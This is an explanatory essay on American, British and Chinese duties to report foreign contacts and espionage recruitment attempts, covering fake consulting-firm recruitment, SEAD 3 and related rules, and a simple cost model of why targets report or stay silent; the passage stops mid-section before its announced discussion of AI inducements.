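# Duties to report foreign contacts and recruitment attempts, and their use as a model for AI inducements

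## How spies recruit insiders, and why targets are asked to report it

Governments usually require people they trust with secrets to report certain dealings with foreigners, and above all any attempt to recruit them as spies. The requirement is part of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating spying by others. When a foreign service makes a secret offer to an official, the official is the first person on their own side to know about it, and often the only one, so the easiest way for the official's agency to find out is for the official to report it.

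Most of the published evidence on how well reporting duties work is American, because the United States has released more of its rules, studies and case files than other countries. This evidence is also relevant to the newer question of whether governments or companies could require people in sensitive jobs to disclose offers, threats and appeals from AI systems.

### What the recruiter is buying

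A security clearance is official approval to see classified information up to a stated level. According to the Justice Department (2024), Korbein Schultz, a US Army analyst it indicted, was eligible for material up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers intelligence that needs more protection than the ordinary Top Secret rules provide. Junior clearance holders can also be useful to spies, since a junior sailor may know a ship's weapons and routines better than an admiral does.

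In *Covert Connections*, the US Air Force officer Caleb Lisenbee gives the usual explanation for why foreign intelligence services recruit people. The Pentagon's physical and technical defences stop most attempts to collect secrets by machine, and as those defences improve, staff become more attractive targets. Some things are also hard to steal from a server, such as a government's intentions or the practical know-how an engineer needs to copy a weapon. Two intelligence specialists told Lisenbee that even five-year-old information can be highly valuable to an adversary, so former staff remain worth pursuing.

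A recruitment approach is any step an outsider takes to get an insider's secret help, from a friendly first message to an open offer. The inducement may be money, a favour, blackmail, affection or an appeal to ideals. In the approaches that Western agencies now warn about most, it is nearly always money disguised as a fee for legitimate work.

### From the advert to the regular payment

Intelligence officers traditionally divide recruitment into stages: spotting a person with access, assessing what might motivate them, befriending them, testing them with small requests, making the offer openly, and then handling them as a source. These stages can also take place online. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites for fake consulting firms with names such as Centrik Global Consulting and GeoIndopacific. According to the Justice Department, the operators had been creating the sites since November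 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, to reach current and former holders of security clearances. US officials link the operators to Chinese intelligence, but the operators deny that any foreign government was involved.

Spotting takes the recruiter almost no effort, because candidates come forward by themselves. The firms advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant", and their notices on LinkedIn and other hiring platforms pointed to the websites. Lisenbee cites an earlier fake advert that drew more than 400 CVs, 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with clearances. The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint warning about such adverts a week before the seizures. According to the version in the Government of Canada's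 *Safeguarding our secrets*, recruiters rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.

The recruiter then assesses the applicant through a job interview, which is always remote. The recruiter asks about the applicant's contacts in government, or asks a soldier or sailor about their unit, home base or ship. Real employers also ask about past duties, so the applicant has an ordinary reason to answer. This technique is called elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through seemingly ordinary conversation, and it does not require a job advert. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026), US Army officials warned in 2024 of strangers on Reddit and Discord who ask service members innocuous questions, such as what they think about Taiwan or Ukraine, and then gradually ask more sensitive ones.

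Befriending a target used to be slow, but it can now be quick. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), lists as warning signs heavy flattery and a hiring and payment cycle that takes a few weeks, when a real employer's would take months. Murray (2024), in *Coast Guard warns members*, notes that some recruiters invent common ground, such as having attended the same college. Other recruiters still work slowly. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, corresponded for five years with a US Air Force security specialist. The specialist endorsed him on LinkedIn in at least eight categories, and each endorsement made Yeo look safer to the next person he contacted.

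After the interview, the target writes a paid trial report on a topic such as China's trade relations or defence in the Indo-Pacific. If it goes well, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged material for the next report, and moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The Five Eyes agencies say the pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, with more for sensitive content. The target, who by this point is the recruiter's source, is often paid through an online payment service, from the account of someone they have never met.

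The moment most people would recognise as recruitment, when a spy admits to being one, may never come. Canadian officials observe that recruiters may hide their true affiliation throughout, so that the target can plausibly deny knowing about it. An official who waits for an unmistakable offer from a foreign service may therefore never report the contact. The signs a target can notice come earlier, and each is unremarkable on its own, such as an oddly generous fee, an unnamed client or a payment in cryptocurrency.

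### How a small fee becomes a hold

Lisenbee notes that writing a short paper from public sources is legal in many Western countries. He describes paying for such a report as the way a recruiter gets a hook into a potential source. This works even though the first report contains nothing secret.

In 2024, Army officials described offers that included $1,000 for a two-page paper. NCSC tells current government employees to declare all outside work, including gig work, and to get permission in advance. An Army civilian who accepts such an offer without declaring it and getting permission already has something to explain, even before sharing anything sensitive. Each later paper asks for only slightly more than the last, but the employee has more to confess after every payment. New Zealand's domestic security agency, NZSIS, says in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time candidates realise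 the employer is not genuine, they have often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Schultz's case followed this path. Shortly after he received his clearance, someone claiming to represent a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance-work platform and asked for analyses of US military capabilities, particularly about Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. Fox News, citing court documents, reported that the demands then became more specific and came to include technical manuals, operational procedures and intelligence assessments. Schultz supplied dozens of sensitive documents for about $42,000. The Justice Department says he continued for the money, despite clear signs that his client was connected to the Chinese government.

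So a recruiter can keep a hold on someone without threatening them. Some people stay silent because they fear exposure and others because they like the income, and from outside the two look much the same. A promise of lenient treatment might persuade a frightened target to report, but it offers little to one who is content with the arrangement.

### Whom the recruiters look for now

Since early 2025 recruiters have had more potential targets. The second Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and by late January 2026 some 212,000 federal workers had left, about 61,000 of them from the Department of Defense, according to figures from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service cited by Nextgov/FCW. Many of these people had specialised knowledge and needed work. In March 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported that a network of companies run by a secretive Chinese technology firm was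 advertising jobs to recently dismissed government staff. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had uncovered the network. He said that the wider network of fake firms was also trying to recruit AI researchers. He later found more than 100 websites in a related network. One listed a job for a business analyst with the "ability to obtain a U.S. security clearance".

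A dismissed employee still knows the secrets and is still legally bound to protect them, but no longer works near a security officer who might hear about a strange offer in casual conversation. NCSC directs anyone who suspects an approach to the nearest FBI office, and contacting the FBI about a LinkedIn message is a bigger step than mentioning it to a security officer at work.

Recruiters also exploit discontent among people still in their posts. In November 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown had put about 750,000 employees on unpaid leave, Lieutenant General Anthony Hale, then the Army's intelligence chief, warned the Army's more than 1.1 million soldiers and civilians about fake recruiters. *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns* (Seck, 2025) and The Washington Times (2025) both covered the warning. Hale said that foreign governments were looking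 for personnel who were seeking jobs, voicing dissatisfaction or describing money trouble. People post all of these things in public, so a recruiter can do much of the assessing before making contact.

The fake firms pursued reporters and trade consultants as well as officials, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting. CNN journalists spoke to 12 people the firms had contacted. Current and former FBI staff told CNN that even unclassified papers, taken together, can expose weaknesses in US security policy.

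It is much less clear how often these approaches succeed. Nextgov/FCW counted at least five cases in 2025 in which prosecutors announced charges against current or former government personnel for passing on sensitive information, compared with one or two a year in the previous three years. Nearly all began with online contact. But many of the offences dated from 2024 or earlier, before the dismissals, and the rise may partly reflect more active prosecution. Lesser says he does not know how many people the fake firms have recruited. There is good evidence that recruiters are seeking out dismissed and unhappy staff, but little evidence that such staff are more likely to agree.

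### Volunteers and recruits

Some spies volunteer instead of being recruited. Joseph Schmidt, a former Army sergeant, approached Chinese intelligence himself and 17 days later received the Chinese work visa he had long wanted. The U.S. Army's *Former JBLM Sergeant sentenced to four years in prison* records that he had searched the web for "Can you be extradited for treason". He was later sentenced to four years in prison.

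Schmidt received no offer that he could have reported, and someone who seeks out a foreign service is unlikely to report himself. A duty to disclose approaches can therefore work only on people who are recruited, and its value depends partly on what share of spies were recruited. Past cases help to estimate that share.

Fake job adverts slightly blur the line between volunteers and recruits. The applicant writes first, as a volunteer would, but is still a recruit, because they believe the employer is genuine and the recruiter designed the advert to attract them. Because they remember applying for a job, they may not think of it as an approach to report.

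### What a report can do

A self-report, meaning a report people make about their own contacts or conduct or about an approach made to them, can first end the approach before it compromises the target. This depends almost entirely on timing, because on the day of the first message the target has nothing to explain. According to Murray, Coast Guard counterintelligence officers tell members that it is much better to report early than to say later that they took a payment without knowing what it was for.

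Reporting an approach can also warn others. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) describes how, in late 2025, one of the fake firms offered a former senior State Department official money for an assessment of US policy priorities in Venezuela. Weeks later, a US operation captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The official spoke anonymously to reporters to alert other former staff, and said of the approach, "They knew their target well here." A colleague's account of a particular firm asking a particular question is harder to ignore than a general warning about flattering offers.

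Reports also give investigators leads. The FBI traced the 13 websites through people who came forward because something seemed wrong. They had noticed unusual payment methods, among other things, according to an FBI official cited in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026). None of them needed to prove that the client was a spy. An odd detail from one person means little by itself, but investigators can match it with the same detail from another.

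Leads of this kind do not stop a determined recruiter for long. Less than a month after the seizures, the China specialist Bill Hayton asked on X whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was contacting Western security analysts was a Chinese front. His question led researchers to a wider network of suspicious sites. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes the network.

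### Why the offer has to be secret

Secret recruitment works by keeping targets apart. If a recruiter made the same offer to forty analysts together in their office, it would fail, because each would see the others listening and someone would call security. When the recruiter messages them privately, each analyst decides alone, knows only what the recruiter chooses to reveal, and cannot tell whether anyone else has had the same message. The recruiter needs only one of them to accept, and refusals do the recruiter no harm as long as those who refuse keep quiet.

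A hypothetical example shows how much recruiters depend on that silence. Suppose a recruiter approaches 1,000 clearance holders one after another, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 percent. Now suppose that each target also has a 10 percent chance of reporting the approach instead, and that the first report ends the campaign. The recruiter then succeeds only if someone accepts before anyone reports. The chance of that is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.10), or just under 5 percent, even though nine targets in ten would still not tell their agency.

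Real campaigns are harder to stop than this. One advert reaches many people, and The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* puts the number of adverts in the thousands. The first report doesn't normally end a campaign either. About two and a half years passed between the creation of the first of the 13 websites and their seizure. A report breaks the secrecy between one target and the agency, but the other targets remain as isolated as before until the agency acts on the report or tells them about it.

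## What the rules oblige people to report

The main American rule on reporting is Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3). The Security Executive Agent (2017), a role held by the Director of National Intelligence, issued it to give every executive agency the same minimum list of reportable matters. Agencies may add to the list, but they may relax it only where it conflicts with operational needs, and then they must arrange equivalent reporting.

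A recruiter may never admit to working for a foreign government, so the wording of the list matters a great deal. A duty that begins when a stranger asks for secrets comes too late to prevent most of the entanglement, but one that begins with any foreign acquaintance covers much of ordinary life. SEAD 3 includes both kinds of duty.

The directive took effect on 12 June 2017 and was still in force in 2026. *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission page last reviewed on 9 July 2026, applies the directive as issued in December 2016, and it appears not to have been amended since.

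### Whom SEAD 3 binds

SEAD 3 applies to "covered individuals", which include everyone who works for the executive branch and either has access to classified information or holds a sensitive position. A sensitive position is one whose occupant could do material harm to national security even without seeing classified documents. Contractors, subcontractors, consultants, licensees and grantees count if they have such access or hold such a position. The term also covers cleared staff of state governments and private bodies, and staff of Congress and the courts whom the executive branch vetted.

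The directive exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, federal judges whom the President appoints, and state governors. It also exempts the White House staffs of the President and Vice President, unless the President or Vice President decides otherwise. Most of these officials can see secrets because of their office and hold no clearance, so the directive's main penalty, loss of clearance, can't be applied to them. They are also among the people foreign intelligence services would most like to befriend.

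Former staff are a more practical gap. The directive applies to people who have access or hold a sensitive post, and the penalty it names is losing that access or post. An analyst whom the government dismissed in 2025 may have neither, but the fake consulting firms were looking for such people.

### Foreign contacts outside work

Each agency sets its own rules for foreign contacts that are part of the job. SEAD 3 covers all other contacts in two clauses, which apply at every clearance level.

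One clause requires people to report unofficial contact with a "known or suspected foreign intelligence entity". This means any foreign organisation or person, state or non-state, including terrorists, that conducts intelligence activities to acquire US information, hamper US intelligence, influence US policy or disrupt US systems. The report must give the service involved, the people contacted, the dates, the nature of the contact and the likelihood of further contact. Few people ever knowingly meet a spy, so the clause applies mainly to suspected cases, but the directive does not define how much suspicion is enough.

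The other clause covers foreign nationals with no apparent link to spying. People must report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact in which they exchange personal information with one. A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or US national, so even a long-term permanent resident counts. The rule applies whether the two met in person or online. After the first report, people must provide an update only if the relationship changes significantly.

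The phrase "personal obligation" comes closest to describing recruitment, because someone who has taken a favour or a fee from a foreign client may feel obliged to that client even if they are not friends.

Limited or casual public contact is exempt, unless another clause applies. The exemption sits awkwardly beside the words about personal information. Read literally, those words would cover a tourist who swaps phone numbers with a stranger on a train. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021) narrowed them for contractors, whom the agency supervises on the Pentagon's behalf. Under the letter, an exchange is reportable only if it meets three conditions:

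- The employee knows the foreigner's name and nationality, either at the time or afterwards.
- The employee gave out information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find, and that the employee would not willingly make public.
- The contact has happened more than once, or the employee expects it to.

The tourist on the train would normally not have to report the contact under the third condition, and someone who gives a foreign acquaintance only their published work address would not have to report it under the second.

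### Attempts to obtain secrets

The clause closest to describing recruitment requires people to report "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement", "regardless of means", to obtain classified information or other information that the law specifically forbids them to disclose. It appears in the lists for Secret and Top Secret access and for the corresponding sensitive positions.

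An attempt is enough to trigger the duty, so a target who refuses the offer and blocks the sender must still report it. The clause does not specify who makes the attempt, so it covers an American stranger, a criminal gang and a foreign officer alike, and its wording does not limit it to human recruiters. The report must include the dates, the people involved, the method of contact, any electronic address, the type of information sought and the background.

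As written, the clause covers only attempts to obtain secret information. The fake consulting firms usually begin by requesting a paper based on public sources, so the clause does not apply until the recruiter asks for more.

### What higher access adds

People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any foreign citizenship or passport. People with Top Secret access must report all of this, plus foreign bank accounts, foreign property, direct involvement in foreign business, voting in a foreign election, adopting a non-citizen child, marriage, live-in partners, and foreign roommates who stay longer than 30 days. Most of these items concern ties or weaknesses that a recruiter could use.

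Holders of Top Secret access must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. The fake consulting firms usually pay less than that for a single report, and the directive does not specify whether a series of small fees counts as one gain. The Army analyst Korbein Schultz earned several times the threshold in total, but a source who receives the same sum in small instalments could argue that no single payment was reportable.

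At every level, people must submit an itinerary for private foreign travel and, with some exceptions, get approval before they leave. The travel report includes the names of foreign companions and any planned contact with foreign governments, companies or citizens.

### Deadlines and penalties

Under SEAD 3, people must report an activity before they take part in it, or as soon as possible after it starts. This rule suits a marriage or a holiday better than a recruitment approach, which the target does not plan. The directive sets a deadline in days only for certain travel reports, which are due within five business days of return. Agencies can set stricter deadlines, and the NRC requires most reports within five days of the event.

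People who fail to report can face administrative action, up to loss of their clearance. SEAD 3 has no criminal penalty of its own, but someone whose whole job involves classified work may lose the job, and often the career, if they lose the clearance.

SEAD 3 builds on *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995), which required clearance holders to report all contacts with people, including foreign nationals, who seek "in any way" to obtain unauthorised access to classified information. The order's sanctions section covers people who knowingly and wilfully grant eligibility or allow access in breach of the rules, but does not mention people who fail to report an approach. Under the order, clearance holders were "encouraged and expected" to report on colleagues, and SEAD 3 later made these reports compulsory.

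The order also gives people who lose their clearance a written explanation, and the supporting documents within 30 days of asking, so far as the law and national security allow. They may hire a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of whom must come from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would damage national security, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It also requires clearance holders to let investigators see financial and travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. The government can therefore examine a former employee's bank records under set conditions, even after that person no longer has to report under SEAD 3.

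### Contractors and the military

Private companies follow part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A Federal Register (2020) notice brought SEAD 3 into this regulation so that all cleared contractor staff would report under a single national plan. The eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the government's online edition of the rule, also requires the company itself to report efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee.

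The elicitation wording is broader than SEAD 3's because it does not require the information to be secret. A stranger who asks an engineer about the size of the team could trigger the duty to report. The company must also promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its sites. It may telephone first but must follow up in writing.

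Defense Department personnel have further duties under the department's Directive 5240.06, *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2013). Service members who violate specified provisions can face punishment under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobedience of orders and regulations. GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards, in its entry *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)*, lists a later version, from August 2020, under which civilian employees can face disciplinary action.

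Of these rules, the Army's has the strictest deadline. Under the Department of the Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025), soldiers, Army civilians and Army contractors must report listed incidents to Army counterintelligence within 24 hours. Missing the annual training does not excuse a failure to report. The regulation also provides for action against people who invent reports or obstruct someone else's, so a commander who discourages a soldier from reporting may face consequences as serious as those for a soldier who fails to report.

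| Rule | What makes an approach reportable | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12968 | Someone seeks unauthorised access to classified information | None stated | None specified for silence |
| SEAD 3 | Suspected foreign intelligence contact, certain foreign ties, or an attempt to get protected information | Beforehand, or as soon as possible | Administrative action, including loss of clearance |
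| 32 CFR part 117 | Anyone tries to elicit information from a cleared employee | Prompt written report to the FBI for possible espionage | Company discipline on a graduated scale; SEAD 3 penalties also apply |
| Directive 5240.06, as the Army applies it | Contacts and incidents on the Army's lists | 24 hours | Military justice for soldiers, workplace discipline for civilians, contract measures for contractors |

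People in uniform can therefore face military punishment. A civilian engineer who does not report the same message risks losing their job and clearance, though lying to investigators about it later could be a crime.

### An engineer's consulting offer

Suppose an engineer works on radar for an American defence contractor and holds a Secret clearance. A woman who calls herself Grace Tan, and says she is a Singaporean at a consulting firm in Singapore, messages him on LinkedIn to praise his work and ask whether he takes part-time projects. He probably has no duty to report this yet, because he has no particular reason to suspect she is a spy, his profile is public, and a single message from a stranger is close to the casual contact that SEAD 3 exempts.

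He replies, and Tan asks for a CV with his home address, salary and phone number. If he sends it, he must report the contact, because the exchange meets all three conditions in the Defense Department's letter to contractors: he knows her name and nationality, the details are private, and both expect to talk again. But if Tan had posed as an American, sending the same CV would not have triggered this clause, because it covers only contacts with foreign nationals.

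At the video interview, Tan asks the employee which programmes his team supports and where the company tests its radars. The company has to report an effort to elicit information from a cleared employee, but it can do so only if he tells its security officer. If a full answer would reveal anything classified, the elicitation clause of SEAD 3 applies as well. The clause probably also applies if the answer would reveal export-controlled technical data, since federal law restricts the release of such data to foreigners.

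Tan then offers $1,500 for a six-page paper drawn from public sources. No SEAD 3 item at the Secret level squarely covers a foreign side job, although his employer may have its own rule about outside work. With Top Secret access, he would probably have to report the job beforehand as direct involvement in foreign business. The fee is far below $10,000, but it may create a "personal obligation" to a foreign national he already knows. He would have to report that at any level if the relationship continues.

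After two papers, Tan asks for something "not available online" and suggests an encrypted app. The engineer must report this even if he refuses, because he now has good reason to suspect that foreign intelligence is involved and Tan has asked for protected information. His company must write to the FBI. If he were a soldier, the Army would expect his report within 24 hours. He would also have to explain the $3,000 in fees and the CV, which he should have mentioned weeks earlier.

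The duty to report is clearest at the last message, when the engineer has the most to lose by reporting. Before that, whether the engineer must report depends largely on facts the recruiter controls, especially the nationality she claims. The contractor rule is harder to evade because it depends on what someone asks rather than who they appear to be.

### Britain and China

British law puts more weight on accepting the money. Under the National Security Act 2023, it is an offence to obtain a benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, its source. A British engineer in the same position could commit this offence by taking a fee after the signs had become obvious, even without handing over a secret. The Act does not make it an offence to keep quiet about an approach. To get people to report, Britain relies on official guidance and on the conditions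 of security vetting, which require clearance holders to report changes such as a new live-in partner. The government's Think Before You Link campaign, for example, advises staff to report suspicious online profiles to their security manager.

China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, obliges all citizens and organisations that discover espionage to report it promptly, whether or not they have access to secrets. Anyone who knows of another person's espionage and refuses to give investigators evidence when asked can be punished. The law's definition of espionage covers state secrets as well as other documents and data bearing on national security and interests, so people have to guess what counts. A separate law requires staff in posts that involve secrets to get approval before leaving the country, much as SEAD 3 does for private trips.

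A universal duty to report would close the gap that the American rules leave for dismissed employees. It would also give officials a reason to question almost anyone who deals with foreigners. The American rules avoid this by tying the duty to a post that the person chose to accept.

### Vague thresholds

Even with that limit, the American rules have drawn criticism for their breadth. When the Defense Department issued Directive 5240.06 in 2011, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that it "effectively deputizes millions" of military and civilian employees as counterintelligence agents or informants, and noted that employees who fail to report could be punished. The directive's list includes attempts to obtain "classified or sensitive information", and "sensitive" can cover a great deal.

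Officials have sometimes made SEAD 3 sound broader than it is. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, told its staff they must report all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts, but the directive exempts casual public contact. An employee who relied on the agency's summary would report far too much, or decide that nobody could comply and stop trying.

Guidance can fix part of this. Contractors can apply the three conditions for exchanges of personal information to an actual conversation. But the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency wrote these conditions only for contractor staff who have, or are seeking, eligibility for classified access. People in sensitive posts without a clearance must instead ask the government office they work for.

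Some vagueness may be useful, because recruiters can read SEAD 3 too and stay below any precise threshold, such as the $10,000 figure. A sensible compromise would be a short, exact list of compulsory reports, plus an invitation to mention anything else that seems odd. An employee could then lose a clearance for not reporting something only if it was plainly on the list.

The number of reports can be a problem even where the wording is clear. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities would have had to report their foreign trips one by one. The Defense Department delayed the travel requirement until August 2022 while DCSA built a tool for uploading trips in bulk. Travel reports contain little about recruitment, but they go through the same security offices and into the same system as reports about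 suspicious strangers.

### Foreign families and foreign-born scientists

The contact rules burden some employees far more than others. An employee whose relatives are all American citizens may never need to report a family tie. An employee in close touch with twelve relatives abroad must report each one's citizenship and occupation, and how often they speak. If a relative's circumstances change, the employee must also judge whether the change is significant enough to report.

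Some agencies ask for more. The NRC requires clearance holders to report other people who have a parent, sibling, spouse or child living in a country with potentially adverse interests. If a colleague mentions visiting his mother in such a country, a clearance holder could have to report it, even though neither the colleague nor his mother has done anything wrong.

Defenders of the rules can point out that foreign services do exploit families, and that a relative the agency already knows about is less useful for blackmail. SEAD 3 requires only one report of a stable relationship, and Executive Order 12968 forbids discrimination by national origin in granting access. Yet the same order requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and a person with many foreign ties gives them more reasons for doubt. The ban on discrimination cannot remove this disadvantage, because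 it comes from the person's ties rather than their ancestry.

Scientists of foreign origin have a further reason to worry because of how related disclosure rules have been enforced. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage, and under it also prosecuted academics for concealing Chinese ties from universities and funding agencies. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom they had accused of hiding such ties in a grant application. The department ended the initiative the next month and acknowledged that it had fed a perception of bias.

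Those cases did not arise under SEAD 3, which covers only scientists who have classified access or hold a sensitive post. The directive also carries no criminal penalty. But a researcher deciding whether to accept a cleared project, or to answer an email from a former classmate in Shanghai, may not draw that distinction. The likely result is that some scientists avoid harmless foreign contacts and others avoid government work, and the reporting system records neither choice.

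The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has exempted contractor staff from reporting foreigners they meet solely through official duties, unless a bond of affection or obligation develops. Contractor staff at a multinational company need to report a continuing association only if it involves such a bond or intimate contact. An American engineer can therefore work with a German colleague every day without filing a report, but may have to file one if they become close friends.

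### Reporters and lawmakers

SEAD 3 also requires people to report contacts in which the media seek classified or otherwise protected information, "whether or not the contact results in an unauthorized disclosure". The definition of media includes anyone who gathers or publishes information about national security, so a blogger or a think-tank researcher could count. The report must name the outlet and its representative and describe the purpose of the contact.

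Under this rule, officials report a journalist's questions through the same system as a spy's. A reporter on the intelligence beat may legitimately ask dozens of officials about a secret programme, and the agency could use the officials' reports to work out what the reporter knows and who might be helping. Officials who foresee this have a reason to avoid the press, even when they could give a harmless answer. The rule does exempt media contacts that are part of an official's job, and it does not cover a reporter who asks only for public information.

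The Defense Department's 2021 letter is narrower for contractors. It calls for a report when the media show interest in protected information and an inquiry finds that someone mishandled or disclosed classified material. An employee cannot know when a reporter calls what a later inquiry will find, so the second condition makes more sense as a test for the company's report to the government than for the employee's report to the company. The letter also leaves the underlying regulation unchanged, and a cautious employee would still tell the security officer.

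Reporting duties can also serve a political purpose. President Trump signed the executive order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) on 20 November 2026, shortly after Democrats won control of Congress. According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), the order requires federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged. A company that refuses could lose its contract and be barred from future ones.

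The administration defends the order by saying that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they cannot rely on it to stay confidential. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege, the power to keep certain deliberations secret, to resist congressional inquiries. But ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the privilege is far from absolute and that disputes over it can be long. It also describes the order as part of a wider effort to resist investigations by the incoming Democratic majority, which has made government contracts a leading target.

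Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that companies caught in such a dispute must choose between an existential risk to their business now and contempt proceedings later. A firm that depends on federal work will probably risk contempt, because the administration can cancel a contract well before a contempt case reaches a judge.

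The order is not a counterintelligence rule, since it binds companies whether or not they handle secrets and makes them disclose contact from elected lawmakers doing their job. SEAD 3 has no comparable requirement, and its definition of media expressly excludes government bodies, so a letter from a congressional committee is not a reportable media contact. The two still work similarly, in that a person or company that receives a message must tell the executive branch about it or risk losing their livelihood. Like Clinton in 1995, Trump used an executive order, so he did not need a vote in Congress, whose inquiries the order covers.

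## Why a target reports, stays silent or accepts

A reporting rule works only if the person who receives the message follows it, and even a loyal person may not. A clearance holder can turn a recruiter down, delete the conversation, tell nobody, and still sincerely believe they have done their duty.

### The choice of a loyal target

A small model shows what might change that person's mind. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published study. Suppose a target is certain to refuse the recruiter, so that the only open question is whether to report. Let c be the cost of reporting, R any reward for it, s the chance that the agency later discovers the silence, and d the penalty if it does. Reporting costs c − R, and silence costs s·d on average. The target reports only if

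c − R ≤ s·d

Suppose the nuisance of making one report is the unit, so c = 1, and there is no reward. If the agency discovers 2 percent of failures to report and the penalty is 20 times as bad as the nuisance, the expected penalty for silence is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. That is less than the nuisance of reporting, so this loyal person stays silent.

The cost c includes the risk that a report could count against the employee's security clearance, as well as the time it takes to fill in a form. SEAD 4 (Security Executive Agent, 2017), a companion to SEAD 3, sets out how officials decide who may hold a clearance. One possible ground for concern is evidence that foreigners are trying to make a person more vulnerable to pressure, and an honest report of a recruitment approach supplies that evidence. SEAD 4 also counts prompt reporting in the person's favour, but the employee has to trust an unknown official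 to give the reporting more weight than the approach.

SEAD 3 provides no reward for reporting. Some people get satisfaction from exposing a spy or doing their duty, so R is above zero for them even without payment.

To change this target's choice through punishment alone, the agency would have to raise the penalty, d, from 20 to 50. But losing a clearance is already close to the worst penalty an employer can impose. Making reports easier would help, but the burden of reporting, c, would have to fall by more than half. The remaining option is to raise s, the chance that silence is discovered, from 2 to 5 percent, which is hard when the only witnesses are the target and the recruiter.

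### Test approaches

An agency can get around this by sending its own people test approaches, which are fake recruitment attempts, to see what they do. The agency always learns when someone stays silent about a test. If 5 percent of all approaches are tests, s rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. The average loss from silence is then 1.38, so the same person reports. A test share of just over 3 percent would be enough, or about 32 tests for every 1,000 genuine approaches.

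Tests have this effect only if staff believe they happen. An agency that tests people secretly and never mentions it will learn how they behave without giving anyone else a reason to report. The penalty for failing must also be severe enough. Suppose the agency sends people who fail a test on a training course, which they find only 5 times as bad as filing a report. Silence is then, on average, 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.63 times as bad as reporting, so the target keeps quiet again. A fair test must also go far enough to trigger the duty to report, because someone who ignores a flattering first message from a stranger has probably broken no rule.

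The FBI has used fake approaches in criminal investigations. Robert Hoffman retired from the US Navy in November 2011 after 20 years as a cryptologic technician. He had held a Top Secret clearance and had regular training on reporting suspicious contacts "without delay", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Sailor Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Attempted Espionage*. In autumn 2012 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer emailed him. Hoffman replied that he was willing to build trust and wanted a job or payment in return. Three times that September and October he left encrypted thumb drives in the hollow of a tree in Virginia Beach, and some of the answers on them were classified. He was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

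The FBI aimed this sting at Hoffman specifically and was not running a routine test. It apparently became interested in him after he visited Belarus in late 2011, according to RFE/RL. Prosecutors charged him with attempted espionage, so he went to prison for what he handed over and not for failing to report Vladimir. A case like this may still make other people more likely to report, because they learn from it that an apparent Russian recruiter may be working for the FBI.

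Hoffman's lawyers argued at his bond hearing that the agents had entrapped him (UPI, 2012). This objection has less force against routine tests, because a tester can stop as soon as the target ought to have reported and does not need to coax anyone into a crime. Some organisations have measured whether staff report such tests.

### Refusing a bribe without reporting it

The target accepts a bribe only if b − m − q·F is greater than both payoffs from refusing, R − c and −s·d. Here b is the value of the bribe, m is the target's moral discomfort at taking it, q is the chance of being caught and F is the punishment for spying.

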